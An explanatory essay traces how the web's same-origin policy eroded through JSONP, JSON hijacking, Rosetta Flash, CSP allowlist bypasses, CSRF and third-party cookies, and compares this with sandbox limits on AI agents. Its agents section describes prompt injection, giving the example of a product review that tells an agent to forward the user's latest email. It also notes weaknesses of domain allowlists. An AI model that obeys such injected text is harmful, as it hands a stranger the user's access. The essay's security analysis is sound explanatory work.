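# Will isolation rules for AI agents erode? The record of the web's same-origin policy

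## What origins and agent sandboxes keep apart

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script on one website from reading data that belongs to another. Browsers have enforced some form of it since the mid-1990s. They need it because most web pages carry scripts, small JavaScript programs written by strangers, and the browser that runs them also holds the user's logins to email, banks and employers. The web security company PortSwigger explains in *Same-origin policy (SOP)* that the browser sends login data along with its requests, so without the rule a hostile page could load the user's webmail and read it.

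AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser or a command line. It too handles material from strangers while it has the user's access, and developers limit the files and network addresses it can reach. These limits and the same-origin policy are both isolation rules, meaning enforced limits on what a program may read, change or contact. Such rules block some useful work, and the people affected ask for exceptions. Web developers have won many exceptions in thirty years, and some of them badly weakened the same-origin policy. Whether the limits on agents will weaken in the same way is an open question, and the web's record is the longest available for studying it.

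### What counts as one origin

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), an internet standard that engineers usually call RFC 6454, defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. The scheme is the part before the colon, normally `http` or its encrypted version `https`. The host name identifies the server, and the port is a number that identifies one service on that server. Most addresses leave out the port, so the browser uses 80 for `http` and 443 for `https`.

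The table compares several addresses with `http://store.company.com/dir/page.html`. The example is adapted from Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy*, an old reference page from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

| Second address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://store.company.com/dir2/other.html` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://store.company.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different scheme |
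| `http://news.company.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different host (another subdomain) |
| `http://store.company.com:81/dir/page.html` | No | Different port |
| `http://store.company.com:80/dir/page.html` | Yes | 80 is already the default port for `http` |

The definition includes the scheme because otherwise an attacker on the network could alter a page that arrives unencrypted and use it to read the encrypted pages of the same host. It includes the full host name because one organization may run servers that should be isolated from each other. Barth's example is a university where students publish pages at `example.edu` and staff manage grades at `grades.example.edu`. But the definition ignores the path, so all the students' pages share one origin, and a script on one student's page can read another's. Barth calls this granularity "a historical artifact" of how the security model evolved.

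### What the rule blocks and what it lets through

The same-origin policy mainly blocks reading. A script cannot inspect a page from another origin in another window or frame, or read the response to a request it sends to another origin.

The same-origin policy still lets a page display images, apply style sheets and run scripts from any origin, and show another site's page inside a frame. A page can also send information to other origins, because its links can lead anywhere and its forms can submit their contents to any server. *Same Origin Policy*, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, summarizes the division by saying that one origin may send information to another but may not receive information from it. A page can make the ordinary requests that fetch an address or submit a form, but by default it cannot send another origin the requests that replace or delete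 a file.

Without the permission to send, according to W3C, each origin could link only to itself and there would be no web. The permission to embed lets a page include content from other sites. Embedding an image reveals its height and width, as Barth notes, which is a small leak. Embedding a script is a much larger concession, because the browser gives the script all the rights of the page that includes it. Developers later used this to share data between sites, a technique called JSONP. A site can also choose to let others read its responses, today mostly through CORS.

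### From Netscape's patches to a written standard

The rule arose at Netscape, which made the Navigator browser. According to Web Development History, Netscape announced JavaScript at the end of 1995 and first included it in Navigator 2.0, released in March 1996. The same release introduced frames, regions of a page that each hold a separate document. Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020), the second of whom created JavaScript, write that each frame had its own global variables, but all the frames on a page shared one pool of objects in memory, and scripts could pass objects between frames. This arrangement did not by itself separate documents from different servers, which helps explain why Netscape needed a rule.

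At first Netscape had no general solution and patched security holes one at a time. *Security Holes and Security Hobbles*, in the period programming manual *JavaScript: The Definitive Guide*, describes several of them. In Navigator 2.0, a script could open a window too small to notice, load the browser's list of cached files into it, read the links on that list, and submit the user's browsing history to a server through a hidden form. A similar trick listed the folders on the user's disk. Another made the browser send an email whenever someone visited a page, which gave the visitor's email address to the page's owner. Netscape patched many of these holes in version 2.0.1, but researchers found new ones almost at once.

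After more bad press, Netscape released version 2.0.2, which barred scripts from reading the contents of any window or frame that came from a different server. The manual's author thought the ban especially important for companies with a firewall, since it stopped a script from the internet from browsing the company's private pages through an employee's browser. Netscape's *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x* instead dates the policy to Navigator 2.0 itself, with "necessary coverage fixes" in the next two releases. Both accounts can be right if the first version of the rule was partial. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 shipped without the ban, and a script could list the programs in a user's Windows start menu.

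Safety also conflicted with working software from the first year. A passage in the same manual, *The Data-Tainting Security Model*, notes that some of Netscape's restrictions broke harmless scripts that had run correctly in earlier versions.

Barth first wrote down the core definition as an internet standard, RFC 6454, in December 2011, some fifteen years after Navigator 2.0. By then the policy had, in Barth's words, "evolved largely organically", and the RFC left many details to other specifications. The written definition helped with small discrepancies such as default ports. Netscape's table of examples treats an address with `:80` as a different origin from the same address without it, whereas RFC 6454 fills in the default port first and treats the two as the same origin. Today's HTML standard, in WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, calls origins "the fundamental currency of the web's security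 model" and says that browsers isolate different origins "to varying degrees".

The access that the same-origin policy allows varies between browsers. In *Same-Origin Policy*, Schwenk, Niemietz and Mainka (2017) tested one part of the policy, the access that scripts have between a page and the resources embedded in it. This part had no formal specification. Each of their 544 test cases loaded a resource in a particular way and checked what a script could read, change or run. In 129 cases, or 23.71%, at least one of the ten browsers tested behaved differently from the others. Just over half of the differences involved style sheets, and nearly all of those came from differing implementations of CORS, a mechanism for making exceptions to the policy.

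The researchers chose the tests to cover known edge cases, so that figure does not mean that browsers disagreed on a quarter of ordinary web use. Some disagreements arose only because some browsers were stricter than the rest, but at least one was a security hole. Internet Explorer and Edge let a script read style sheets from other origins, so if a site served different style sheets to logged-in visitors, an attacker's page could tell whether the user was logged in there. Schwenk and colleagues confirmed the attack on a real site, and Microsoft acknowledged the bug.

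### Cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery

Two attacks work even when a browser enforces the policy correctly. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script to run inside another site's page, with that site's rights. Suppose a forum copies users' comments into its pages without checking them. An attacker posts a comment that contains a script, and the browser of everyone who opens the page runs it as if the forum had written it. The origin check does not help, because the script is now inside the right origin. The script can read whatever the page can read, such as a user's medical records in Barth's example. This happens because browsers grant authority by address, and everything active at an address gets all of it. XSS is an old attack, but it still ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking from a US nonprofit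 research organization, as it had the year before.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits the permission to send. One site makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's login attached. For example, a user who has logged in to a bank visits a hostile page, which submits a hidden form to the bank's address for transfers. If the browser attaches the login and the bank checks nothing else, the bank treats the request as an ordinary instruction from its customer. The hostile page cannot read the bank's reply, but by then the money has moved. A browser cannot prevent this by forbidding requests between sites, because that would also forbid links. CSRF ranked third on the same list.

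Yang, Stefan and colleagues, in *Toward Principled Browser Security*, trace such attacks to a conflict between isolation and sharing. Many web applications need code and data from other origins, and browser makers accommodated them case by case. This explains CSRF rather well but XSS only in part. XSS usually begins with a site's own failure to check what it publishes, but the all-or-nothing rights within an origin then make that failure much more damaging.

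### Agents, sandboxes and prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. The user's request goes into the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The model writes a call to a tool, such as one that opens a page or runs a command. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the context window, then the model produces its next step. After twenty steps, the window may hold the user's request, a private email, two web pages and the output of a program, all in one sequence. Developers can label each piece with its source, and they train models to take the labels into account. But training only makes the model tend to do this, and doesn't provide an enforced check like a browser's comparison of two origins.

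Enforcement has to come from outside the model. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files a program can touch and which network addresses it can reach. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to write software, might be able to change files in one project folder and download from a few approved sites. The operating system blocks everything else, whatever led the model to attempt it. The word is older than language models. *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x* explains that in Java, another programming language, "sandbox" meant the limits within which downloaded code had to run.

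Permission prompts, which are requests that the user approve one action before it runs, also have a precedent at Netscape. Communicator 4.0 let digitally signed scripts request powers beyond the usual limits, and if necessary the browser displayed a dialog in which the user could grant or refuse them. The powers listed in a later edition of the guide, Oracle's *JavaScript Security*, include reading any file on the computer's disks and sending mail in the user's name.

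Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize reviews of a product, and one review contains an instruction to open the user's mailbox and forward the latest message. The agent has to read the review to do its job, but if it also follows the instruction, the reviewer has gained use of the user's access. This closely resembles XSS, in which an attacker also supplies something that should be mere content and a program acts on it with somebody else's authority. But a web developer can convert the characters that begin a script into harmless symbols, and the browser will then reliably display the text instead of running it. Ordinary language has no characters that mark the start of an instruction, so training can make a model less likely to obey injected text but cannot rule it out in the same way.

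The same-origin policy separates one site's data from another's inside a browser, whereas a typical agent sandbox separates the agent from the rest of the computer and the network. The sandbox does not separate the sources that the agent has already read, which limits the comparison with the web. Once a private email and a hostile page are in the same context window, the sandbox can still restrict where the agent sends data, but it cannot separate the email from the page.

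### How an isolation rule erodes

Erosion is the weakening of an isolation rule as exceptions are added, defaults are loosened or users switch the rule off. Exceptions can be compared by who wanted them, who could grant them, whether they were on by default, and whether anyone could later withdraw them. It matters who can grant an exception because the person who gains from it is often not the one whose data it exposes. An opt-in exception applies only if the exposed party asks for it, so a site that does nothing stays protected. An exception that is on by default exposes every site until its developers learn of the danger and act. Exceptions tend to get harder to withdraw as more software comes to depend on them.

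A rule erodes when a browser maker or standards body loosens what it permits. In an early case, JavaScript: The Definitive Guide recounts that Netscape relaxed its new ban in Navigator 3.0 through a setting called `document.domain`, so that large sites spread over several servers could read their own pages. A rule can also erode in use, when it stays the same but people turn it off on their own machines. Communicator 4.0 stopped web pages from loading script files off the user's disk, which Navigator 3.0 had allowed. Users could restore the old behavior by adding one line to their preferences file, which Netscape published with a warning that it "opens a security hole".

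The four questions are easy to answer for that preference. It probably benefited people whose pages the new version had broken. The user granted the exception, it was off by default, and the user could undo it by deleting the line. The design is cautious on paper, but how cautious it was in practice depends on how many people added the line and then forgot about it, which we can't learn from a browser's published rules.

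## Scripts loaded from other sites, and JSONP

A page can run a script from another site by including a `script` tag with the script's address. The browser fetches the file and runs it without comparing origins. *The Unexpected Dangers of Dynamic JavaScript* (Lekies, Stock and colleagues, 2015) traces this to the original idea of hypertext, in which a page could include images and other material from anywhere. Sites now use script tags to load visitor statistics, advertisements and shared code libraries from the companies that maintain them.

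A script loaded from another site has all the rights of the page that includes it, so an advertising company's script on a newspaper's page can read and change everything there. Much of the usefulness of these scripts depends on that access, since a library that draws menus, for example, has to change the page.

The page that loads the script cannot read its text, but it can observe what the script does, because all scripts on a page share the same global variables. The browser also sends the user's cookies for the other site with the request. Sites use these small records to recognize logged-in users, so the server may reply with a script written for that user.

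### How JSONP reads data across origins

Around 2005, many developers wanted to build "mash-ups", pages that combine data from several services. Scripts usually fetched data with a browser function called XMLHttpRequest, which the same-origin policy restricted to the page's own server. Bob Ippolito's blog post *Remote JSON* (December 5, 2005) listed three workarounds. A site could relay the data through its own server, which doubled the traffic and added delay. It could use Flash, Adobe's browser plug-in, if the other site had published a file allowing this. Or it could load the data as a script, but each service did this differently and the page had trouble telling when the data had arrived.

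Ippolito proposed a standard form for the script method and named it "JSON with Padding", or JSONP. JSON is a text format for data that borrows its syntax from JavaScript. The padding is a piece of text, chosen by the requesting page, that the server puts in front of the data. In practice it is nearly always the name of a function. Suppose a page wants to show a list of bookmarks held by another service:

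```html
<script>
  function showBookmarks(list) {
    // display the list on this page
  }
</script>
<script src="https://bookmarks.example/list?callback=showBookmarks"></script>
```

The first script defines a function. The second tag makes the browser request a file from the bookmark service and pass along the function's name. The service wraps its data in a call to that function and returns this:

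```js
showBookmarks([{"title": "A JavaScript tutorial", "saved": 2005}]);
```

The browser runs the reply as a script, which calls the page's function with the data. The same-origin policy would have blocked the page from reading a response from another origin, but it allows the page to run a script from one, so the page receives the data.

Large services took up the method quickly. Willison (2005), in *JSON and Yahoo!’s JavaScript APIs*, reported on December 16 that nearly all of Yahoo's web services now accepted a callback, the usual term for the function name in the request. Willison called this "a Really Big Deal" because scripts anywhere on the web could now use Yahoo's data. The bookmarking site del.icio.us had offered something similar for a while. Three days later Brent Ashley, who had been trying out ways to fetch data into a page since 1998, published a post with the title *JSON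 trumps Ajax for Mashups* (2005). ("Ajax" was the common name for the XMLHttpRequest approach.)

This requires the page to trust the other site completely. A weather service that is supposed to return temperatures can return any program instead, and so can anyone who breaks into its server. Ippolito wrote in the original proposal that a page would be "toast" if the remote host sent malicious code. A site can now reduce this risk for an ordinary library by recording a fingerprint of the file, so that the browser refuses to run a file that does not match. The *Security* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, an annual survey of the web, found such fingerprints on about a quarter of pages. But they are little help with JSONP, because its replies change with the data.

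JSONP is also a crude way to fetch data. In the university lecture *Cross-domain Communication*, Nikiforakis points out that a page has no proper way to handle a failed request. A service can identify the requesting site only by checking the Referer header, which names the page that made the request and which attackers can remove. CORS has since replaced JSONP for most new work.

### JSON hijacking

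The method also works for pages that the service never meant to share data with. If the reply contains private data, a hostile page can load it with a `script` tag, and the browser will attach the visitor's cookies to the request. This is called JSON hijacking, or more generally cross-site script inclusion.

Gmail was an early case. It kept each user's contact list at a predictable address as a JavaScript array, which is a list of values. In 2005 Jeremiah Grossman discovered that any page could load this address as a script if its visitor was logged in to Gmail. The file did not call a function or store the array under a name, so the page had no obvious way to read the contacts. *Advanced Web Attack Techniques using GMail* (Grossman, 2006) explains that browsers of the time built an array by calling a built-in function named `Array`, which a page could replace with its own. Grossman's replacement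 picked out the email addresses as the browser filled the array and displayed them on the page. Google fixed the problem within a few days.

A year later the contacts leaked again. Google was now supplying the list to its own Video, Spreadsheets and Notebook services from an address that accepted a callback, so an attacker no longer needed Grossman's trick. *Gmail Contact List Exposure* (2007), a post on an unofficial blog about Google, reported a fix after one day. Readers then found the same list at several other Google addresses and posted updates as these stopped working one by one. heise Security reproduced the theft and noted in *Web sites were able to steal Gmail contact lists* (2007) that Grossman had reported the problem to Google a year before. Google had evidently repaired the address in that report but kept serving private data as scripts.

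W3C's *Same Origin Policy* page concludes that a site should not rely on the policy to keep anything confidential that happens to parse as a script. Many sites did rely on it. Lekies and colleagues logged in by hand to accounts on 150 popular sites and used a browser extension to fetch every script with and without the login. If the two copies differed, they checked whether the difference came from the user's data. About a third of the sites generated scripts that depended on the user's data, and more than 80% of those sites were open to attack. In the milder cases an attacker could learn who the visitor was, and in the worst could take over the account. Ordinary CSRF defenses did not cover these scripts, because developers apply those defenses to requests that change something on the server, and loading a script does not.

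Attackers have used the technique for surveillance. The Taipei Times (2015) reported that 15 Chinese web services, including Baidu and Taobao, had left JSONP flaws unpatched, although a Chinese security forum had publicized the problem in 2013. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Launches Watering Hole Attacks on Political Dissidents*, Jaime Blasco of the security company AlienVault found attackers using such flaws against visitors to Uyghur, Islamic and NGO websites. Visitors who used a VPN or Tor to hide their location could still be identified, because their browsers sent their Baidu or Taobao login through that connection too. The Record's *Chinese espionage tool exploits vulnerabilities in 58 widely used websites* describes a later tool that did the same on a larger scale.

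### Rosetta Flash

The callback also let attackers choose the first characters of a reply from someone else's server. *Abusing JSONP with Rosetta Flash* (Spagnuolo, 2014) showed that they could fit a whole program into those characters.

The attack depended on two behaviors of Adobe's Flash plug-in. A Flash program could send requests, with the user's cookies, to the site that hosted it and read the replies, even when embedded in a page on another site. The plug-in also ran any file that looked like valid Flash if the embedding page declared it to be Flash. Most JSONP services accepted only letters, digits, underscores and dots in a callback, but normal Flash files contain many other bytes, so Spagnuolo, then at Google, wrote a tool that converts any Flash file into an equivalent one containing only permitted characters.

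An attacker could then pass the entire program as the "function name". The server repeated it at the start of its reply, and the plug-in ran it as a program hosted by that server. The program could read any page on the server that the user could read, not just the data that the JSONP service was meant to share.

Several Google domains and YouTube were vulnerable until Google fixed them shortly before publication. On the day Spagnuolo published, Twitter, LinkedIn, Yahoo, eBay, Instagram and Tumblr still had vulnerable endpoints, which are addresses where a server answers requests from programs. Security specialists already knew of the weakness, but according to Spagnuolo, even large companies put off dealing with it until somebody produced a working tool.

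Adobe released a fix on July 8, 2014, and then needed three more, the last in September 2015. Google, Facebook and GitHub added an empty comment to the start of their JSONP replies so that an attacker no longer controlled the first characters. Several web frameworks made similar changes. These fixes stopped JSONP replies from running as Flash programs but left JSONP in place. Spagnuolo also advised sites to keep JSONP off sensitive domains.

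### Content Security Policy and its lists of domains

By then browsers had a new defense against cross-site scripting, and JSONP weakened that too. Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a site tell the browser which scripts may run on its pages. Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, shipped the first experimental versions in 2011. The site sends the policy along with the page, traditionally as an allowlist of domains:

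```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src https://cdn.example.com; object-src 'none'
```

With this policy, the browser runs scripts only from `cdn.example.com` and loads no plug-ins. It also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page. If a bug in a forum lets an attacker put a script into a comment, the policy doesn't fix the bug, but the browser won't run the script because it is either inline or from an unlisted domain.

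A CSP that lists allowed script domains works only if every listed domain serves only harmless scripts. If `cdn.example.com` has a JSONP endpoint, the attacker can insert a script tag that loads that endpoint, with malicious code in the callback parameter. The server copies the code into its reply, and the browser runs it because the reply comes from a listed domain. The endpoint's owner has little reason to remove it, since it doesn't harm the owner's own site and the owner may never have heard of CSP.

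In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, all at Google, measured how often this happened. They searched Google's web index, which covered about 106 billion addresses on a billion hosts. Nearly 1.7 million hosts had a policy, but many were shops running the same software with identical settings, and removing duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies. To find JSONP endpoints, the researchers looked for addresses with parameters such as `callback`, changed the value, and checked whether the new value appeared at the start of the reply. They found JSONP endpoints on 194,908 domains.

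They also looked for AngularJS, a popular library that evaluates expressions written in a page's text. An attacker who can load it from a listed domain can make inserted text run as code, even on a site that doesn't use the library. Finally, they checked for mistakes in the policies themselves, such as allowing all inline scripts.

| Policies | Number | Allow any inline script | List an unsafe domain | Can be bypassed, all causes |
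|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 84.38% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced and meant to stop XSS | 22,425 | 87.63% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict | 2,437 | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The best-known figure, almost 95%, is fairly weak evidence about allowlists, because most of those policies allowed all inline scripts, which defeats the purpose whatever domains are on the list. The strict policies are a better test, because they allowed neither all inline scripts nor scripts from every host. Over 40% of them (1,015) still listed an unsafe domain, and in 968 of those a JSONP endpoint was enough to get around the policy. A policy counts as "bypassed" here if it would not stop an attacker who had already found a place to insert code, whether or not the site had such a place.

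Longer lists were easier to bypass. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and at that length the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies. Of the 15 hosts that appeared most often, 12 let an attacker bypass any policy that listed them, and two more did so if the policy also allowed a common JavaScript function that runs text as code. Several of the 15 belonged to Google. The ten most harmful domains were enough to bypass 68% of all policies, but removing their JSONP and AngularJS files would hardly have helped, because other listed hosts would still have allowed bypasses of 66%.

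A later version of CSP let sites list a particular path on a domain instead of the whole domain, which could block a JSONP endpoint elsewhere on that domain. But browsers ignore the path when a listed address redirects to another one, because enforcing it could reveal private information about where the redirect leads. An attacker who finds a redirecting address on any listed domain can therefore still reach the JSONP endpoint.

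Domains on an allowlist can also change hands. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues tracked the policies of 10,000 highly ranked sites over time and found that attackers could get past some seemingly secure allowlists through domains that had expired or that the site's developers had misspelled. Whoever registers such a domain can serve scripts to every site that lists it. All this also matters for coding agents, whose sandboxes often use domain allowlists to limit internet access.

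### Nonces, and how weak policies still are

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that sites should approve individual scripts instead of listing domains. Each time the site sends a page, it generates a nonce, a random value used only once, and puts it in the policy and in the tag of every script it approves. An attacker cannot guess the nonce, so the browser refuses to run any script the attacker inserts, even one that points to a JSONP endpoint on a trusted domain.

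But many legitimate scripts load further scripts, which would lack the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed a keyword, `strict-dynamic`, that extends a script's approval to the scripts it loads and makes the browser ignore the list of domains. This is itself an exception, added so that existing software would keep working. The drawback is that if an attacker can influence which address an approved script loads from, the browser will run whatever is there, whereas a list would at least have limited the attacker to certain domains.

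Google's experience with Google Maps Activities suggests that the trade was worthwhile. The application's developers adopted a policy with a list in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to it that year as the surrounding software changed. The list grew to 15 long paths and still included at least one JSONP endpoint. The scripts already carried nonces, so switching to `strict-dynamic` required no rewriting, and the developers had not needed to change the policy again by the time the paper appeared. This evidence comes from one application at the company that proposed the method, and a site without nonces would need more work.

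Ten years later, most sites have no CSP. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* describes a crawl of the million most popular sites on June 13, 2026. Of the 819,002 that responded, 170,057 (about 21%) had a CSP. Among those policies, 46.8% contained `unsafe-inline` (the keyword that allows all inline scripts), 24.7% used a nonce, and 1.6% used `strict-dynamic`. Report URI sells tools for managing CSP, but its figures are simple counts of keywords.

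Web Almanac's 2025 figure looks worse, with `unsafe-inline` in 92% of the policies that restrict scripts. Report URI counts every policy, and many sites use CSP only for other purposes, such as upgrading connections to `https`. Both figures somewhat overstate the weakness, because some sites include `unsafe-inline` alongside a nonce, which makes browsers ignore it. The clearest improvement is in the use of nonces, which appeared in under 1% of script policies in 2016 and about 20% in Web Almanac's count, though the two studies sampled the web differently. Neither recent survey tested whether the listed domains host JSONP endpoints, so they don't show whether the remaining allowlists are any safer.

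Developers often keep `unsafe-inline` because removing it would break their pages. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites a study by Steffens and colleagues in which 86% of sites would need the keyword because scripts on their pages added inline code. Some of this code comes from third parties, so the site's owner may be unable to fix it.

### Who granted the exception

Developers of mash-ups wanted JSONP, and so did services such as Yahoo that gained users from it. But no browser maker or standards body decided to let sites read each other's data this way. JSONP was possible because browsers already let pages run scripts from any site, and by 2005 much of the web depended on that.

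Some sites opted in to the exception, and others were exposed to it by default. A service that added a callback had chosen to share its data, although it often could not control who received it. Gmail had made no such choice in 2005, and its contact list was exposed because the file was valid JavaScript. Sites that put a JSONP host on their CSP allowlists had not chosen the exception either.

A service could shut down its own endpoints, as Google eventually did with the contact list. But the exception was not a separate feature, so browser makers could remove it across the web only by blocking all scripts from other sites. That would have broken the advertisements, statistics and shared libraries on a large share of web pages.

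## Cookies sent with requests from other sites

Gmail's contact list leaked because the browser attached the user's cookies to a request that a hostile page triggered. For most of the web's history, browsers did this with every kind of request, including those that fetch an image or submit a form. Nobody had to argue for this exception to the same-origin policy, because cookies came first. Netscape included them in a test version of Navigator in September 1994, about a year and a half before it released Navigator 2.0 with JavaScript.

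### How browsers choose which cookies to send

The web's basic protocol treats each request as if it were the browser's first, so an online shop needs a way to recognize a customer who filled a basket a minute ago. It can use a cookie, a short piece of text that the server sends with a reply. The browser stores the text and returns it with later requests. After a login, the text is usually a random number that the server has linked to the user's account, and the server treats anyone who sends that number as logged in.

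```
Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Domain=site.example
```

This example comes from *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), a draft revision of the cookie standard. The browser returns this cookie to every path on `site.example` and on all its subdomains. Without the `Domain` part, it would return the cookie only to the exact host that set it.

A cookie belongs to a host or domain and a path, not to an origin. The port doesn't affect cookies, and neither does the scheme unless the server marks the cookie `Secure`, which restricts it to encrypted connections. In Barth's university example, a script on a student's page at `example.edu` could set a cookie for the whole domain. The browser would then also send it to `grades.example.edu`, whose server might be unable to tell it from one of its own.

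Online shops wanted the wider scope so that they could take card numbers on a secure server separate from their public one. Lou Montulli of Netscape explained this on a conference call in December 1995, according to minutes later posted by Hedlund (1997), a member of the group that was standardizing cookies. Limiting each cookie to a single server would have forced existing sites to rebuild, only fifteen months after cookies first appeared.

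The participants also knew that Netscape's rule for which hosts could receive a cookie was faulty. The browser counted the dots in a domain name, which did not work for addresses such as `reston.va.us`. Browsers now use a list of public suffixes, endings such as `com` and `co.uk` that a registry controls. A public suffix and the label to its left, as in `site.example`, make up a registrable domain. The hosts under that domain belong to the same "site", so a site often includes more than one origin.

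None of these checks depended on which page had caused the request. The browser sent a cookie if it matched the request's destination. This was simple and often what people wanted. A user who followed a link from a search engine to a shop arrived already logged in, and a page could include a comment box from another service that recognized the reader.

### A forged bank transfer

Suppose a user logs in at `bank.example`. The bank checks the password and sets a cookie. When the user submits the transfer form, the browser sends the account number and the amount to the bank along with the cookie. The bank looks up the cookie, finds the user's account and moves the money.

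While the login is still active, the user opens a hostile page in another tab. It contains this:

```html
<form action="https://bank.example/transfer" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="to" value="12345678">
  <input type="hidden" name="amount" value="1000">
</form>
<script>document.forms[0].submit();</script>
```

The user sees no form, and the script submits it as soon as the page loads. With no further restriction on cookies, the browser sends the bank a request like this one:

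```
POST /transfer HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Cookie: session=8f3a61c2

to=12345678&amount=1000
```

The attacker never learns the cookie's value and doesn't need to. The request looks the same as one from the bank's own page, apart from a few headers that describe where it came from, so a bank that checks only the cookie will make the payment.

Bingler and colleagues attribute the problem to "ambient authority", which the browser supplies automatically. The address and form fields specify what to do, and the cookie identifies the user. An attacker can choose the address and form fields and let the browser add the cookie. Seifried (2009), in *Attack of the CSRF*, listed ING, YouTube, the New York Times and Google among the sites that had been vulnerable to this attack. A browser agent that works in the user's own logged-in browser has the same ambient authority.

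For years each site had to build its own defense, usually a secret token. The bank generates a random value for each login, puts it in a hidden field of its transfer form, and refuses any transfer without it. The hostile page cannot supply the token because the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the bank's form. But the token does not help if the bank has an XSS hole, since an attacker's script running in the bank's page can read the form. The bank's developers must also remember to protect every form that changes something.

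A site could instead use the Referer header to check where a request came from. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, tested this with 283,945 advertisement views and found that networks widely removed the header from unencrypted requests for privacy reasons, so an unencrypted site that required it would have turned away honest users. The header nearly always survived on encrypted connections, so a bank could rely on it. The researchers also described a variant called login CSRF, in which the hostile page logs the victim in to an honest site under the attacker's account. The victim might then save a card number there for the attacker to find. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, judged the existing defenses either incomplete or hard to deploy. CSRF's high place in MITRE's ranking suggests that many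 developers still leave gaps in their defenses.

### The 1997 rule against third-party cookies

The group that standardized cookies worried more about privacy. A third-party cookie belongs to a site other than the one the user is visiting. Suppose `news.example` shows an advertisement from `ads.example`. When the browser fetches the advertisement, it sends the advertising company its cookie, usually with the address of the page the user is reading. If thousands of sites show that company's advertisements, the company can compile a long list of the pages one person has read.

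*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), usually called RFC 2109, was the first formal standard for cookies. It required browsers to refuse third-party cookies in "unverifiable transactions", which are requests whose address the user has no chance to review beforehand. Browsers could include a setting that lifted the ban, but it had to be off by default. Kristol and Montulli argued that such cookies might violate users' expectations of privacy and "could also be a security problem".

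Advertising companies objected within weeks. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick, an advertising network, asked the group to change the rule and suggested leaving the choice to browser makers. He argued that a ban by default was practically a complete ban, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Hedlund replied that this was the intention, and called it "deplorable" to ask for changes to an agreed standard for commercial gain. Jaye (1997), from the company Engage, proposed a looser definition that would count a request as verifiable if a "user-designated agent" could review it on the user's behalf.

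The rule stayed in the standard, but Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default. Both gave browsers away and sold server software to businesses that ran websites, and many of those businesses wanted advertising, so neither company had much to gain from following the rule. A revised standard in October 2000 kept the restriction, but the major browser makers ignored that one too, and the standards body had no way to make them comply.

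Merriman's argument about defaults also applied in reverse, since few users turned third-party cookies off, and other businesses came to rely on them. According to Bingler and colleagues, companies now use them to sign users in across several sites, detect fraud, measure how often users see an advertisement, and recognize when it changed their behavior. Their November 2026 draft recommends only that browsers be "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit", which is much weaker than the 1997 rule.

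### Safari and Firefox

Apple's Safari has restricted third-party cookies since its early years and has blocked all of them by default since March 2020. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking the cookies of known trackers by default in September 2019. In 2022, Firefox added partitioning, which gives an embedded service a separate set of cookies for each site the user visits. With partitioning, an advertising company has one cookie on a newspaper's page and another on a shop's, and cannot tell from them that the same person visited both. Apple and Mozilla had much less at stake in web advertising than Google did.

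Browsers still treat third-party cookies differently in 2026. Safari blocks them, Firefox partitions them, and Chrome allows them unless the user turns them off. Microsoft Edge, which shares most of its code with Chrome, blocks them from many known trackers. In *Cookies*, a planned successor to the draft by Bingler and colleagues, van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026) warn developers not to expect consistent treatment "for the foreseeable future".

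These restrictions also stop some attacks. If the browser had not sent Gmail's cookies when other sites' pages loaded scripts from Gmail, Grossman's page would have received no contacts. But the restrictions do not stop the forged bank transfer, because submitting the form takes the whole tab to the bank. The bank is then the site the user is visiting, so its cookie is no longer a third-party cookie.

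### SameSite

West and Goodwin, who worked at Google and Mozilla, proposed a defense that covers this case in *Same-site Cookies* (2016). A site can add a `SameSite` attribute to a cookie to stop the browser from sending it with requests that other sites cause. The table shows when the browser sends each kind of cookie.

| Cookie's setting | User follows a link from another site | Another site submits a POST form in the tab | Another site embeds an image, script or frame |
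|---|---|---|---|
| `Strict` | No | No | No |
| `Lax` | Yes | No | No |
| None given, in Chrome since 2020 | Yes | Only if the cookie is at most two minutes old | No |
| `None` | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the browser allows third-party cookies |

Forms normally use POST requests to change something on a server. `Lax` withholds cookies from POST requests sent by other sites but allows them when a user follows an ordinary link, because `Strict` can confuse people. Bingler and colleagues give the example of a user who clicks an emailed link to a project page. If the project site uses `Strict`, the browser withholds the login cookie and the user sees an error. The small exception that `Lax` makes to the new rule leaves a bank that also accepts transfers through an ordinary link open to CSRF.

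At first `SameSite` protected only sites that set it on their cookies. Chrome made the protection the default in 2020 by treating cookies without the attribute as `Lax`. A site that needed the old behavior had to mark its cookies `SameSite=None; Secure`, which required an encrypted connection.

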